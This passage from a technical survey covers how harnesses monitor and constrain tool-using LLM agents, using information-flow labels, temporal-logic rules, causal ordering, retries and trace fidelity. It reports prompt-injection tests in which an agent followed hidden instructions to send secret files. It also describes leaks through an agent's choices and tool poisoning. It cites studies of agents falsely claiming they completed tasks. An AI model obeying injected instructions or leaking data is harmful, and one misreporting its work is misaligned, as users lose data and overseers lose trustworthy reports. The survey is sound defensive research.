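### Labelling smaller pieces of data

When a language model paraphrases a document, nobody can reliably tell which words in the paraphrase depend on which part of the input. Most finer methods therefore give the model's output the labels of everything the model read to produce it. If the salary file is secret, the output is labeled secret even if the model rewrites "92,000" as "ninety-two thousand". The methods differ mainly in how they keep unnecessary text away from the model.

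Fides, Costa and colleagues' system, labels individual values. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, Fides can store the data in a variable and show the main model only the variable's name. The office agent could then open the salary file without seeing its contents. The context would still be public, so Fides would allow the agent to email the receipt. An email that included the variable would be labeled "secret", and Fides would block the agent from sending it to Acme.

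If the agent needs a summary of the file, Fides gives the file to a separate model that has no tools and stores the answer in a new variable, which inherits the labels of the file and the context. The main model can also open a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

Fides enforces explicit secrecy, which prevents data from being copied to the outside but doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. After reading the salaries, an agent might send Acme a public price list only if the average salary is above 50,000 euros. The price list contains nothing secret, but its arrival reveals that the average is above that amount. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out this gap in Fides and presents a programming language for agents, with a proof of noninterference that also covers such choices.

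Fides can also restrict the separate model's answer to a fixed format, such as true or false. A policy may then allow consequential actions based on an answer it would otherwise restrict, because a true-or-false answer carries only one bit. But seventeen such answers can identify any whole number up to 131,071, which is enough for most salaries. A policy that allows these answers for secret data should limit how many the agent can obtain.

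CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, separates planning from untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model writes the whole plan as a restricted Python program, using only the user's trusted request. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. When the second model paraphrases a document, it can change the value of a variable but can't add steps to the plan.

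This separation doesn't prevent leaks without additional rules. If the plan itself says to email the salary file to Acme, the interpreter needs a policy that forbids it. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL doesn't check the flow of data when it has no policies.

RTBAS, Zhong and colleagues' system, hides irrelevant text instead of storing it in variables. It divides the agent's history into labelled regions. Before each step, a screener selects the regions that the step needs, and RTBAS combines their labels. It then masks every region whose label is stricter than the combined label. For Acme's receipt, the screener should select the request, the user's yes and the payment, so the model would write the receipt without seeing the salaries. If the screener selects the salary file, RTBAS asks the user before sending.

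Zhong and colleagues argue that a screener's mistake can make the agent less useful but can't compromise security, because the model never sees the masked text. This is true of the text itself, but the screener reads the full history, so its choice of which regions to mask could still depend on the secret.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which records dependencies between events in a graph. Each message from a model depends on every message in the history that the model received, so a paraphrase stays linked to its source. One of FORGE's policies blocks an external send if it depends on both a secret and untrusted text. For a single agent that keeps its whole history, this amounts to a temporal rule:

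G(send_external → ¬(O read_secret ∧ O read_untrusted))

If the agent has read no untrusted text, this rule allows Acme's receipt, but it also allows the agent to attach the salary file by mistake.

The graph is more useful when several agents work together. One agent might read the salaries while another, which receives nothing from the first, sends the receipt. The graph then has no path from the file to the email, but Rule B would forbid the email if the harness recorded both agents in one trace. The graph does have to be complete. In the shared-folder example, FORGE needs a link between writing the copy and reading it, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a missing link can hide a violation.

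### What finer tracking costs

The following results come from AgentDojo tasks without attacks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The percentages for Costa and colleagues are averages over the four groups of tasks. The times are averages per run, and those for FORGE include runs with attacks.

| Method | Tasks completed without → with the method | Time without → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| one label for the context, Costa and colleagues | 84.3% → 41.9% | – |
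| Fides, Costa and colleagues | 84.3% → 50.0% | – |
| RTBAS with a model as screener | 10% lower | 4.4 s → 9.7 s (banking only) |
| Fides's policy in FORGE | 83.7% → 33.2% | 5.9 s → 10.2 s |
| FORGE's own policy | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 s → 7.7 s |

RTBAS also raised the price of a banking task from 1.5 to 3.2 cents, because it calls the screener before each new message. The FORGE comparison is probably unfair to Fides as a whole. Palumbo and colleagues applied the Fides policy to AgentDojo's built-in agent, and their description doesn't mention the variables that Fides uses to keep the context clean. The low figure may therefore be the result of using a single label.

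FORGE's own policy does better because it checks whether the user asked for the action and where the action's target came from, and may allow the action even if the agent has read untrusted text. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. Fides's policy reduced it to 0.6%, but agents completed about half as many ordinary tasks under it.

The loss in completed tasks also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than an agent with a single label. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the difference was 16 points because o1 was better at using variables. Both models date from 2024, so these figures may overstate the loss for current agents.

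In one of two smaller experiments that tested secrecy directly, Palumbo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a document with hidden instructions to send top-secret files to an outsider. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent sent the files in all five trials. Under the three FORGE configurations, it never sent them and still completed all the harmless tasks.

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on 37 tasks involving private data such as card numbers and addresses. An ideal system would ask the user only when a call needed to reveal private data. Using a model as its screener, RTBAS asked unnecessarily in 3 tasks and failed to ask when it should have in 4. A system that asked before every call asked unnecessarily in 11. The researchers wrote the tasks and judged the calls themselves, so an independent test could give different results.

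### Matching copied values

A simpler method is to search outgoing calls for values that the agent has seen. If an email to Acme contains "92,000", which also appears in the salary file, the harness blocks it. The receipt goes through if it shares no numbers with the file. But this method misses "ninety-two thousand", or a sentence saying that Ana earns twice as much as Ben.

ContrAgent's rules against prompt injection match values in this way. Xiao and colleagues tested them by replaying recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models. The rules blocked calls with side effects if the target came only from a tool's output and was not among the task's legitimate targets.

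Across all the models, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, and wrongly blocked calls caused a loss of only 0.8%. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, with one ordinary task lost. Each check took about 0.16 milliseconds. However, ContrAgent took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a harness in real use doesn't have.

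Xiao and colleagues also report a rate of 1.7% for a version with additional rules, which they derived from the recorded attacks and tested on the same attacks. They describe the result as an in-sample diagnostic, which doesn't show how well the rules would stop new attacks.

The recorded runs are also old, as they come from the results published with AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. Xiao and colleagues use GPT-4o to compare their defence with others. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but attackers may also have found ways to avoid copying an address exactly.

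Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through the text of its reply. In the remaining 18%, the attacker got the agent to make a harmful call using only legitimate values, so there was no suspicious target to match.

### Temporal rules that refer to labels

Labels can also supply propositions for temporal rules. Let secret_content be true when any part of a proposed message has the label "secret". Rule B can then become:

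G(send_external → ¬secret_content)

This allows Acme's receipt and forbids both the salary file and a paraphrase of it, provided that the labels are correct. The formula no longer mentions the read because the label carries that history. Other rules need both a label and an order. For example, an owner might allow secret data to leave only after a director approves its release:

G((send_external ∧ secret_content) → O release_approved)

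*APPA* (2026) supports such combinations by keeping data labels alongside a log of events. A tool's preconditions can refer to both.

Nikolaou and colleagues add temporal rules to CaMeL. CaMeL normally checks its policies when a call is about to run, so a faulty plan may fail only after the agent has already spent time and money on earlier steps. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a finite-state model before any tool runs and uses the model checker nuXmv to test every path through it. One of its rules is:

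AG(call_send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

Here, A means "on every path", and a value is tainted if it depends on an untrusted source. If the plan fails the check, nuXmv returns a path that breaks the rule, and CaMeLoT prompts the planning model to repair the plan.

Checking the plan in advance also helps with response obligations such as Rule C, which a harness can't enforce just by refusing calls. CaMeLoT can reject a plan if any path through it includes a payment with no receipt afterward. Even if a plan passes, the receipt may not be sent, because CaMeL may refuse the email during the run. CaMeLoT can also reject safe plans, because its model lets every loop either repeat or stop at each step, even when the actual program would allow only one of these.

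## What does "before" mean when calls run in parallel or are retried?

A model can write several tool calls in one turn, before it sees the result of any of them. Suppose the office agent writes `pay(17, 400, Acme)` and `ask_user("pay invoice 17, 400 euros, to Acme?")` in the same turn, and the harness starts both at once. The user answers yes after 5 seconds, and the payment returns after 8. If the harness adds each call to the trace when it finishes, the trace is "yes, pay" and Rule A holds. But the payment started before the user answered, so answering no could not have stopped it from starting.

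### Start and end events

A call takes time, so one call comes before another only if it ends before the other starts. If two calls overlap, neither comes before the other. For Rule A, the user's answer has to arrive before the payment starts:

G(pay_start → O yes)

As before, yes becomes true when the user's approval comes back. The trace, omitting the start of the question, is now "pay_start, yes, pay_return", and the rule fails at pay_start.

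A log with one entry per call has to sort the calls by a single moment. The table shows Rule A's verdict for three such logs and for a log with separate start and end events. In every run, the question starts at 0 s and the user says yes at 5 s.

| Run | Sorted by issue | Sorted by start | Sorted by completion | Start and end events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model writes the payment first; it starts at 0 s and returns at 8 s | violated | depends on the tie | satisfied | violated |
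| the model writes the question first; the payment starts at 1 s and returns at 8 s | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| the model writes the payment first, but the harness holds it until 6 s | violated | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

In the second run, the rule passes on all three simple logs, even though the payment started four seconds before the answer. In the third run, the rule fails on the log sorted by issue time, although the payment started only after the answer came back as yes.

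A harness that checks each call before running it can avoid the mistake, because no answer has arrived when the agent proposes the payment. The log's order matters more to someone auditing the run afterwards. It also matters if the rule matches only the name `ask_user`, since that name may already be in the log while the user is still reading the question.

As the third run shows, the harness can hold the payment call until the answer arrives and then run it, instead of refusing it. In that case, the rule should apply when the payment starts, not when the agent proposes it.

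For Rule B, the important moment is when the model writes the email. If it writes `read_file(/hr/salaries.csv)` and `send_email` in the same turn, the text of the email is complete before the file's contents come back. The email can't repeat anything from that file, even if the harness sends it a minute later. A log that puts the read first would still report a violation. This version avoids the false alarm:

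G(read_return → G ¬send_proposed)

### What the providers' interfaces allow

The calls that Claude makes in a single turn have no order, according to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*. A developer's program may run them at the same time or one after another in any order. Claude normally puts calls that depend on each other in separate turns, but it occasionally puts them in the same turn, for example when one call creates a resource and another updates it. Anthropic advises developers to run all the calls anyway. If one fails because it needed another to finish first, the program returns the error to Claude, which makes the call again later.

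This works when the wrong order causes an error. Updating a file before it exists fails, but a payment made before approval still goes through, so the harness has to enforce the order itself.

OpenAI's *Function calling* also allows several calls in a turn and recommends that programs expect them. Each call has an ID that links it to its result. Both companies let developers switch parallel calls off, so that the model makes at most one call per turn. If the harness also waits for each result before the next turn, calls never overlap and all the logs in the table agree. But asking and then paying would take 13 seconds in the example, compared with 8 in parallel.

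A developer could also leave parallel calls on and hold back only the payment. Another option is a single tool that asks the user and then pays, so that ordinary code enforces the order. This follows OpenAI's advice to combine functions that the program always calls in sequence.

Limiting each turn to one call doesn't prevent overlap if calls run in the background. Google's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* describes an interface for voice agents in which calls don't block the conversation by default. The model can keep talking to the user while a slow search runs, so a call from one turn may still be running several turns later. However, Google's *Tool use with Live API* lists Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview as synchronous only, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Live Preview supports both synchronous and asynchronous calls.

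### Ordering calls by model step

AgentLTL's formal definition has no parallel calls. The model proposes one call at each step, and the call's position in the trace is its step number. Elkoussy and Perez mention "step-boundary ordering" in their discussion of results, but they don't define what happens when one step contains several calls, which leaves two plausible readings.

If the calls in a step get consecutive positions, a model that writes `ask_user` and `pay` together satisfies Before(ask_user, pay), even though it wrote the payment without knowing the answer. If the calls share a step number, the rule rejects the run, because Before requires a strictly earlier position and neither call has one. The second reading is safer for confirmations, but it also rejects harmless batches, such as several calculations that don't use each other's results.

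Elkoussy and Perez blame many of the order violations in their benchmark on shortcuts such as batching. In the nested-loop tasks, the result of `tool_a` determines how many times the model must call `tool_b`, so a model that writes the calls to both tools in the same step has to guess the number. Violations of the order between pairs of calls accounted for 55% to 77% of the compliance points that each model lost. However, these figures don't separate batched calls from calls made one at a time in the wrong order, so the effect of batching remains unclear.

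### Causal order

When several agents work together, an event can be in a shared log before every agent has learned of it. Causal order takes this into account. One event causally precedes another in any of these cases:

- The same agent performs both, one after the other.
- The first event sends a message and the second receives it.
- A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

If none of these applies in either direction, the events are unordered, whatever their timestamps.

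*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) illustrates this with a team of coding agents. A TestRunner tests a patch, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer decides whether to merge it into the main code. The Committer receives the TestRunner's report that the patch has passed, and then a proposal to merge. Meanwhile, the TestRunner runs a further check, which fails, but its message about the failure is still in transit when the Committer decides.

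A monitor using a log sorted by sending time would find the failure listed before the decision and block the merge. In causal order, neither the failure nor the decision comes before the other. The latest test result the Committer could have known about is the pass, so Bollig's rule allows the merge.

An event can also come before another in time but not in causal order. Suppose one agent receives the user's approval at 5 s, and another agent starts the payment at 6 s without having heard about it. A rule that requires approval before payment passes if events are ordered by time, but fails if they are ordered by causality, because the approval came first only by chance.

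### Causal Past Logic

Bollig's logic keeps the past-time operators Y and S, which follow the events of a single agent, and adds two ways to refer to other agents. Let last_A(e) be the latest event of agent A that causally precedes event e, or e itself if A performs e.

- @A(φ) holds at e when last_A(e) exists and φ holds there.
- @A.x is the value of the variable x at last_A(e). If last_A(e) doesn't exist, any comparison that uses @A.x is false.

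The part of the merge rule that concerns tests is:

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The first half checks that the test result is for the patch the Committer is considering. The second half requires that the tests have passed and have not failed since. When the TestRunner starts on a new patch, it changes the candidate and sets the status to "pending" in one event, so a pass for the previous patch can't count for the new one. The Security agent has a matching condition.

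The position of a negation matters in this logic. If the Committer has never heard from the TestRunner, @TestRunner(...) is false for any formula inside the parentheses. ¬@TestRunner(status = failed) is therefore true, while @TestRunner(¬(status = failed)) is false. A rule that requires evidence from another agent should put the negation inside the parentheses.

A formula's result can also depend on whether S is inside or outside the @ operator. Bollig asked a coding agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, to write a workflow in which the last agent in a chain had to check whether a pass recorded by the first was still valid. In each of three attempts, the final version gave the right result for all 27 possible sequences of three status updates. In one attempt, the coding agent first put S outside the @ operator, so the formula followed the last agent's own events. For the updates "passed, checking,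 checking", that formula is false, because the last agent only saw "checking" as the latest status. The coding agent found the error through its own tests. Three attempts at one small task are too few to show how often models make this mistake.

### A monitor with vector clocks

To evaluate these rules, each agent keeps a vector clock, a list that counts how many events of every agent are in its causal past. It also stores the truth value of every part of the rules at each agent's latest visible event, along with any variables that the rules use. The agent attaches all of this to every message it sends. The receiver then does the following:

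1. It compares the counts in the message with its own.
2. Wherever the message has a higher count for some agent, it replaces its stored values for that agent.
3. It adds one to its own count and evaluates the rules.

The table shows the Committer's part in the merge example, with the Security agent left out. Each triple counts the events of the Orchestrator (which distributes the patch and proposes the merge), the TestRunner and the Committer. The TestRunner's five events are receiving the patch, recording the pass, sending the pass, recording the failure and sending the failure.

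| Committer's event | Counts in the message | Committer's counts afterwards | Pass still valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| receives the pass | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 3, 1 | true |
| receives the merge proposal | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 3, 2 | true |
| decides to merge | – | 2, 3, 3 | true |
| receives the failure | 1, 5, 0 | 2, 5, 4 | false |

The counts also protect against messages that arrive in the wrong order. If the failure arrived first, the Committer's count for the TestRunner would be 5, so the older message, with a count of 3, could not replace the stored values.

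Bollig proves that the monitor's result at every event exactly matches the formula's meaning at that event. He also formalised the main argument in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but left out some implementation details, such as how the monitor stores its tables. The theorem depends on agents passing information only through messages. If the TestRunner wrote its result to a shared file and the Committer read it there, the clocks would not record the connection.

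For the full merge rule with four agents, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. With a larger set of conditions, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32. In the heaviest test, with 8 agents and 128 conditions on 128 variables, the monitor took about 3 milliseconds to process a send or a receive and added 58 kilobytes. These times exclude encoding and transmitting the messages, which would probably take longer than the checks.

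### A permitted merge can still be wrong

The Committer in the example merges a patch that has already failed a test. An owner may reasonably object that a rule shouldn't allow this.

The Committer can't do better with the information it has, because no local rule can depend on a message that hasn't arrived. A monitor that checks the sequential log can block the merge only if it receives the failure before the decision. If a central harness receives all events immediately, it should use them rather than rely on the Committer's knowledge alone. If the agents run on separate machines, the complete log may not exist until it is too late to block the merge.

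The causal rule is more useful for judging the Committer's conduct because it distinguishes an agent that ignored a failure from one that had not yet been notified of it. An auditor using only the sequential log would blame both agents.

To make wrong merges less likely, the Committer could ask the TestRunner for its current status and wait for the reply before merging. Even then, a check could fail just after the TestRunner replied. To rule that out, the Committer would have to wait until the TestRunner had finished all its checks and declared the result final. This delays every merge, which may not be worthwhile if bad merges are easy to revert. Waiting makes more sense before a payment, which is harder to undo.

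### One charge or two

Retries create a different problem. Suppose the agent pays Acme, the call times out, and the agent tries again:

yes, pay (timed out), pay (succeeded), receipt

The trace is the same whether the first request never reached the bank or the bank carried it out and only the reply got lost. Acme receives 400 euros in the first case and 800 in the second.

A rule's verdict depends on whether pay is true for every request or only for those that return success:

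| Rule | Every request counts | Only confirmed payments count |
|---|---|---|
| at most one payment | violated | satisfied |
| a receipt directly after each payment, G(pay → X receipt) | violated | satisfied |
| a new yes for each payment, G(pay → Y(¬pay S yes)) | violated | satisfied |

A count of requests includes a harmless retry as a second payment, while a count of confirmed payments can miss a double charge. If each request charges Acme's invoice at most once, the true number of charges lies between the two counts. A spending limit should therefore count requests, and a check that the agent has paid the invoice should count confirmed payments.

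In ContrAgent, the system of Xiao and colleagues, a retry raises the counter `Cnt(pay)`, so under a limit of one payment the harness would refuse the retry even if no money had moved. If a request uses up the user's approval, the agent has to ask again before retrying. Like the agent, the user may not know whether the first payment went through, so a second approval doesn't rule out a double charge.

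Under AgentLTL's "block and warn" setting, repeating a blocked call counts as an override, although the model may just be retrying out of habit after an error. In Elkoussy and Perez's experiments, models repeated the call after about 4% of warnings about arguments, but the trace can't show which repeats were deliberate.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. A payment isn't, but a payment service can make retries safe by accepting an idempotency key, a unique code for one intended payment:

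1. The harness creates a key when the user approves the payment, and stores it with the terms.
2. It sends the same key and terms with every attempt.
3. The service carries out the first request with that key and stores the result. If the key arrives again, the service returns the stored result and doesn't pay again.

The harness should create the key, because a model that writes its own could easily use a new one for the retry. The service also has to store the key for as long as retries are possible. If it deletes keys after a day, a retry two days later could produce a second charge.

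The key can also replace the single-use condition in the approval rule. With k for the key and t for the terms, the basic rule becomes:

∀k ∀t G(pay(k, t) → O user_yes(k, t))

This allows any number of attempts, but the service makes at most one payment per key. The formula must still include the conditions on expiry, withdrawal and changed terms. A counter should count each key once, and a total should add each key's amount once.

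### Why rules without "next" survive repetition

If a harness records the same event twice in a row, Rules A, B and C give the same verdicts as if it had recorded the event once. This property, called stutter invariance, holds for every LTLf formula that uses only propositions, "and", "or", "not", F, G, U and W.

This is because the same propositions are true at each event in the longer trace as at the original it copies, and connecting formulas with "and", "or" and "not" can't create a difference. For φ U ψ, suppose ψ holds at some later event of the original trace and φ holds until then. In the longer trace, ψ holds at the first copy of that event, and φ holds at all the copies before it. The same argument works in reverse, because the longer trace skips no event. F, G and W are abbreviations for formulas built from these operators, so the property holds for them too.

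Repeating an event can change whether a rule holds if the rule uses the operator X ("next"). In "pay, receipt", the event after the payment is the receipt, but in "pay, pay, receipt" the event after the first payment is another payment. The past operator Y ("previous") has the same problem, but O ("once"), H ("historically") and S ("since") don't.

This tolerance also limits what such rules can express. A formula without X or Y has the same truth value on "yes, pay" and "yes, pay, pay", so it can't require a new yes for each payment. This is why the single-use rule needs Y. A rule that allows at most one payment needs X, Y, a counter or a key.

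The property covers only immediate repeats at which the same propositions are true. Repeating a payment increases its count, so G(Cnt(pay) ≤ 1) fails on the second payment even though the formula contains no X. A timeout followed by a success isn't an exact repeat either if the rule distinguishes the two.

A duplicate record that arrives late can also cause a rule violation. The corrected reconfirmation rule, G(read → (¬send W confirm)), accepts the trace "read, confirm, send". If the record of the read arrives again after the confirmation, the trace becomes "read, confirm, read, send", which violates the rule. The harness can prevent this by giving every event an ID and discarding any event whose ID it has already recorded.

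## Does the record of a call show what happened in the world?

Every verdict on a trace depends on the trace matching what the tools did. A payment recorded as successful must have gone through, and any email sent must appear in the trace. Monitors generally don't check this. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ContrAgent's counters rely on the surrounding software to report events faithfully, and they leave protecting those reports out of scope.

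The harness receives what a tool returns, which can differ from what the tool changed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calls a tool atomic if its response always reflects the change it made. Many tools are not. A request may cross a network and involve several systems, so the response can get lost or describe only part of the outcome.

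### When the response and the effect disagree

Suppose a payment or an email counts as an event once the tool returns success. The office agent has read the salary file, as in the running example, and then makes one of these calls:

| Tool returns | Actual effect | Example | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| success | yes | the bank pays Acme and returns "paid" | none |
| success | none | the email tool returns "sent", but the mail server discards the receipt | Rule C holds, though Acme has no receipt; Rule B fails, though nothing left the company |
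| failure | yes | the bank pays Acme, but the reply times out | Rule C holds because no receipt seems due; if the user never said yes, Rule A holds too |
| failure | none | the bank rejects the payment and returns an error | none |

The second row is a false success, and the third is a false failure. If the harness counts restricted actions as soon as the agent proposes them, false failures no longer affect Rules A and B, because the payment or email counts whether or not a reply arrives. A false success can still affect Rule A if, for instance, `ask_user` returns "yes" by default when the user closes the window without answering.

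Rule C is harder to fix. If every attempted payment requires a receipt, the agent has to send Acme receipts for payments that failed. If only confirmed payments require one, the agent doesn't have to send a receipt for a payment that succeeded but whose reply was lost. After a timeout, the harness can't yet determine whether a receipt is due.

The first half of Rule B is more reliable because it depends on which text the model has received, and the harness delivers that text itself.

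### Effects that the trace misses

Some calls take effect later. Suppose the agent schedules an email to Acme for the next morning with `/reports/latest.csv` attached, and the mail program fetches the file only when it sends the email. The agent then reads the salary file and copies the salaries into the report. In the trace, the call to send the email comes before the read, so Rule B holds, but the salaries leave the company the next morning. Similarly, if the agent schedules a receipt, Rule C holds even if a colleague cancels the email before it goes out.

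A tool can also do more than its description mentions. If the payment service emails a confirmation to every payee, `pay` sends information outside the company, but a harness that counts only `send_email` misses it. Owners often can't rule this out, because many agents use tools that other people wrote, and a description is weak evidence of what a tool does. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Tool poisoning typically means that a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model.

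Code can act in ways the harness doesn't record. If the agent runs `python report.py` and the script uploads a file over its own network connection, the trace contains one shell command and send_external stays false. The script may also start a background process that keeps running after the command returns.

### Calls that exist only in the agent's words

Users usually read the agent's final message, not the trace. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found 679 reports (10.3%) in which an agent misrepresented its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, although it had reported changing it.

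*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of completion with the state of the system afterwards. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, agents claimed to have finished in 75.8% of failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%. The paper calls these cases "false success" as well, but here the false report comes from the agent, and the tools may have returned accurate results.

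A trace of tool calls handles such claims well. If the agent pays Acme, sends no receipt and tells the user that it did, Rule C still fails, because the proposition receipt depends on the email call. The owner can also check the claim itself:

G(claims_receipt → O receipt)

If receipt requires a successful result, this rule covers an example in *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that don't require an attacker. In the example, the email tool returns a failure and the agent tells the user that the email was sent. Recognising that claim requires a text pattern or a model. Elkoussy and Perez's pattern test for answers about code wouldn't help, because it looks up identifiers, file paths and numbers, and "The receipt has been sent" contains none.

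A claim can also be false when every call succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported that it was done. It had created the branch in the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request did not change. The run would still satisfy a rule such as "run the tests before pushing". Overstated success of this general kind made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in the study.

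### The gap between checking and acting

A condition may be true when the monitor reads it and false when the tool runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and Agent-C's refund rule is an example. Before a refund, Agent-C queries the shop's database to check whether the proposed payment method matches the order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes a procedure in which Agent-C then passes the answer to its solver and runs the tool only after the solver has finished. If someone corrects the order's payment method while the solver is running, the refund goes to the old one.

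Agent-C would still count this run as compliant. Its proof is about the value stored in the trace, which was correct when Agent-C read it. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data between the read and the refund, and the proof applies to the actual refund only if that assumption holds.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined how many ordinary tasks have this weakness. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, each needing at least two tool calls. They labelled a task as vulnerable, by hand, if one call reads something and a later call relies on it not having changed. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks as vulnerable. The label means that a change between the two calls could cause harm, not that anyone carried out an attack.

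They tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor tracked the order of calls with an automaton and halted pairs of tools that GPT-4o had labelled as risky. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
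- Fusing two calls into one tool reduced the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds on the Slack tasks.

The monitor did poorly because its labels came only from the tools' descriptions. Whether a pair is dangerous also depends on the user's request and on how the agent uses what it has read.

With all three defences, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about 8 runs to 5. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. A monitor that detected 14% of those 55 would find about 8, so the drop may be only in the vulnerabilities that the monitor could detect.

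Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested web-browsing agents on pages that changed while the model was deciding what to do. In one test, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The agent sees a price of $500, but the price then rises to $700. The agent fails if it buys the ticket anyway. All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. Agents that identify a button by its place in the page's code often coped with layout changes, whereas agents that click at screen coordinates did not. Neither design protected against a changed price.

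Jiang and colleagues' defence watches the page while the model plans, and it cancels the action if it detects a change. This shortens the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second. They acknowledge that a program on the user's side can't close it completely.

To close the gap, the service has to check the condition and act in a single step. With a call such as `buy(ticket, max_price=600)`, the shop can refuse the sale if the price is 700 dollars. For a refund, the harness could send the version number of the order it checked, and the shop would refuse the refund if the order had changed since. A rule can then require every refund call to include a version number, and the harness can check that one is present from the arguments alone.

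### What refusing a call can undo

If the harness refuses a call before the tool starts, it prevents that call's effects but doesn't undo the effects of earlier calls. ContrAgent can also withhold a result after a tool has run, but this doesn't undo what the tool did. If the harness hides the result of a successful payment, the model may repeat the payment as if it had failed.

Elkoussy and Perez also warn about blocking a call that has already had a side effect. If the harness then removes the call from the trace, later checks won't account for the effect. They mention rolling back the action or passing the decision to a human as alternatives to blocking.

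Reversing an effect usually takes another call, such as a refund after a mistaken payment. An owner can require the refund with G(mistaken_pay → F refund), but this rule is a response obligation, so refusing other calls can't guarantee that the refund happens. No call can reverse the effect of an email that Acme has already read.

### Evidence from outside the harness

An owner can look for mismatches by comparing the trace with records that neither the agent nor its harness writes:

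| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| database audit log | changes to the database, whichever program made them | reads, unless the owner has switched on logging for them |
| payment provider's transaction list | each payment and its status, such as pending or settled | payments through another provider |
| operating-system tracing | the files a process opens and the connections it makes | the content of encrypted traffic, and anything on other machines |

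Suppose the harness adds the payment provider's entries to the trace. Let settled(k, t) be true when the provider lists a payment with idempotency key k and terms t as settled, and let F≤24h φ mean that φ holds now or within the next 24 hours. Two rules then require the calls and the outside record to agree:

∀k ∀t G(pay_succeeded(k, t) → F≤24h settled(k, t))

∀k ∀t G(settled(k, t) → O pay_started(k, t))

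The first rule detects false successes. The second detects payments the agent made through a channel the harness doesn't record. It works only if the agent has its own account with the provider, because a colleague's payment from a shared account would also violate it.

A false failure satisfies both rules, but the provider's entry now shows that the payment went through. Rule C can use that entry as its trigger:

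∀k ∀t G(settled(k, t) → (O receipt(k) ∨ F receipt(k)))

The formula needs both O and F because the agent may send the receipt before or after the entry arrives. None of these rules can prevent a payment, since the money has already moved by the time the entry appears. The harness still has to apply Rule A when the agent proposes the payment.

The first rule allows 24 hours because outside records can lag behind. For the same reason, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues check effects with a function that returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The function tests a postcondition, a statement of what should be true after the call. For one step of their invoice task, the postcondition is that a row exists and contains the right invoice number and amount. A test that checked only whether the row exists would accept a partial effect.

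Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested this in a simulator that injected faults such as timeouts and stale reads. At the highest fault level, an agent that checked the postcondition before retrying completed all 25 runs of a customer-registration task, while an agent that retried without checking completed 64%. On an invoice task, both agents completed at least 96% of runs at every fault level. The researchers wrote the postconditions by hand for these two tasks, so the results don't show how well the method would work with real services.

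Their published algorithm can also produce false failures. If the answer is still "unknown" when the algorithm reaches its limit, it returns "failure". It does the same after its last retry, without checking whether that retry worked. A monitor should record "unknown" as a separate outcome, so that a later entry from the provider can settle it.

Outside evidence helps only if it is independent of the tool's response. If the email tool writes both the "sent" response and the log entry before it contacts the mail server, the two will match even if the email is never sent. An agent might also be able to edit the log if it has shell access to the machine that stores it.

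Even good records miss some effects. A mail server's log can show that Acme's server accepted the receipt, but not that anyone at Acme saw it. A database log can show that an amount changed, but not that the new amount is right. If a script uploads the salary file from a machine without tracing, the trace and the outside records may still agree, because none of them contains the upload.

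## Where does a trace begin and end?

Even an accurate record has to start and stop somewhere, and moving the cut can reverse a verdict. Harnesses often check one session at a time. In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues start every session with an empty event history and with counters and stored values at their initial settings. The table shows what happens if the office agent works in two sessions:

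| Rule | Monday | Tuesday | Checked separately | Checked as one trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | pay | Tuesday violates the rule | satisfied |
| B | read_secret | send_external | both days satisfy the rule | violated |
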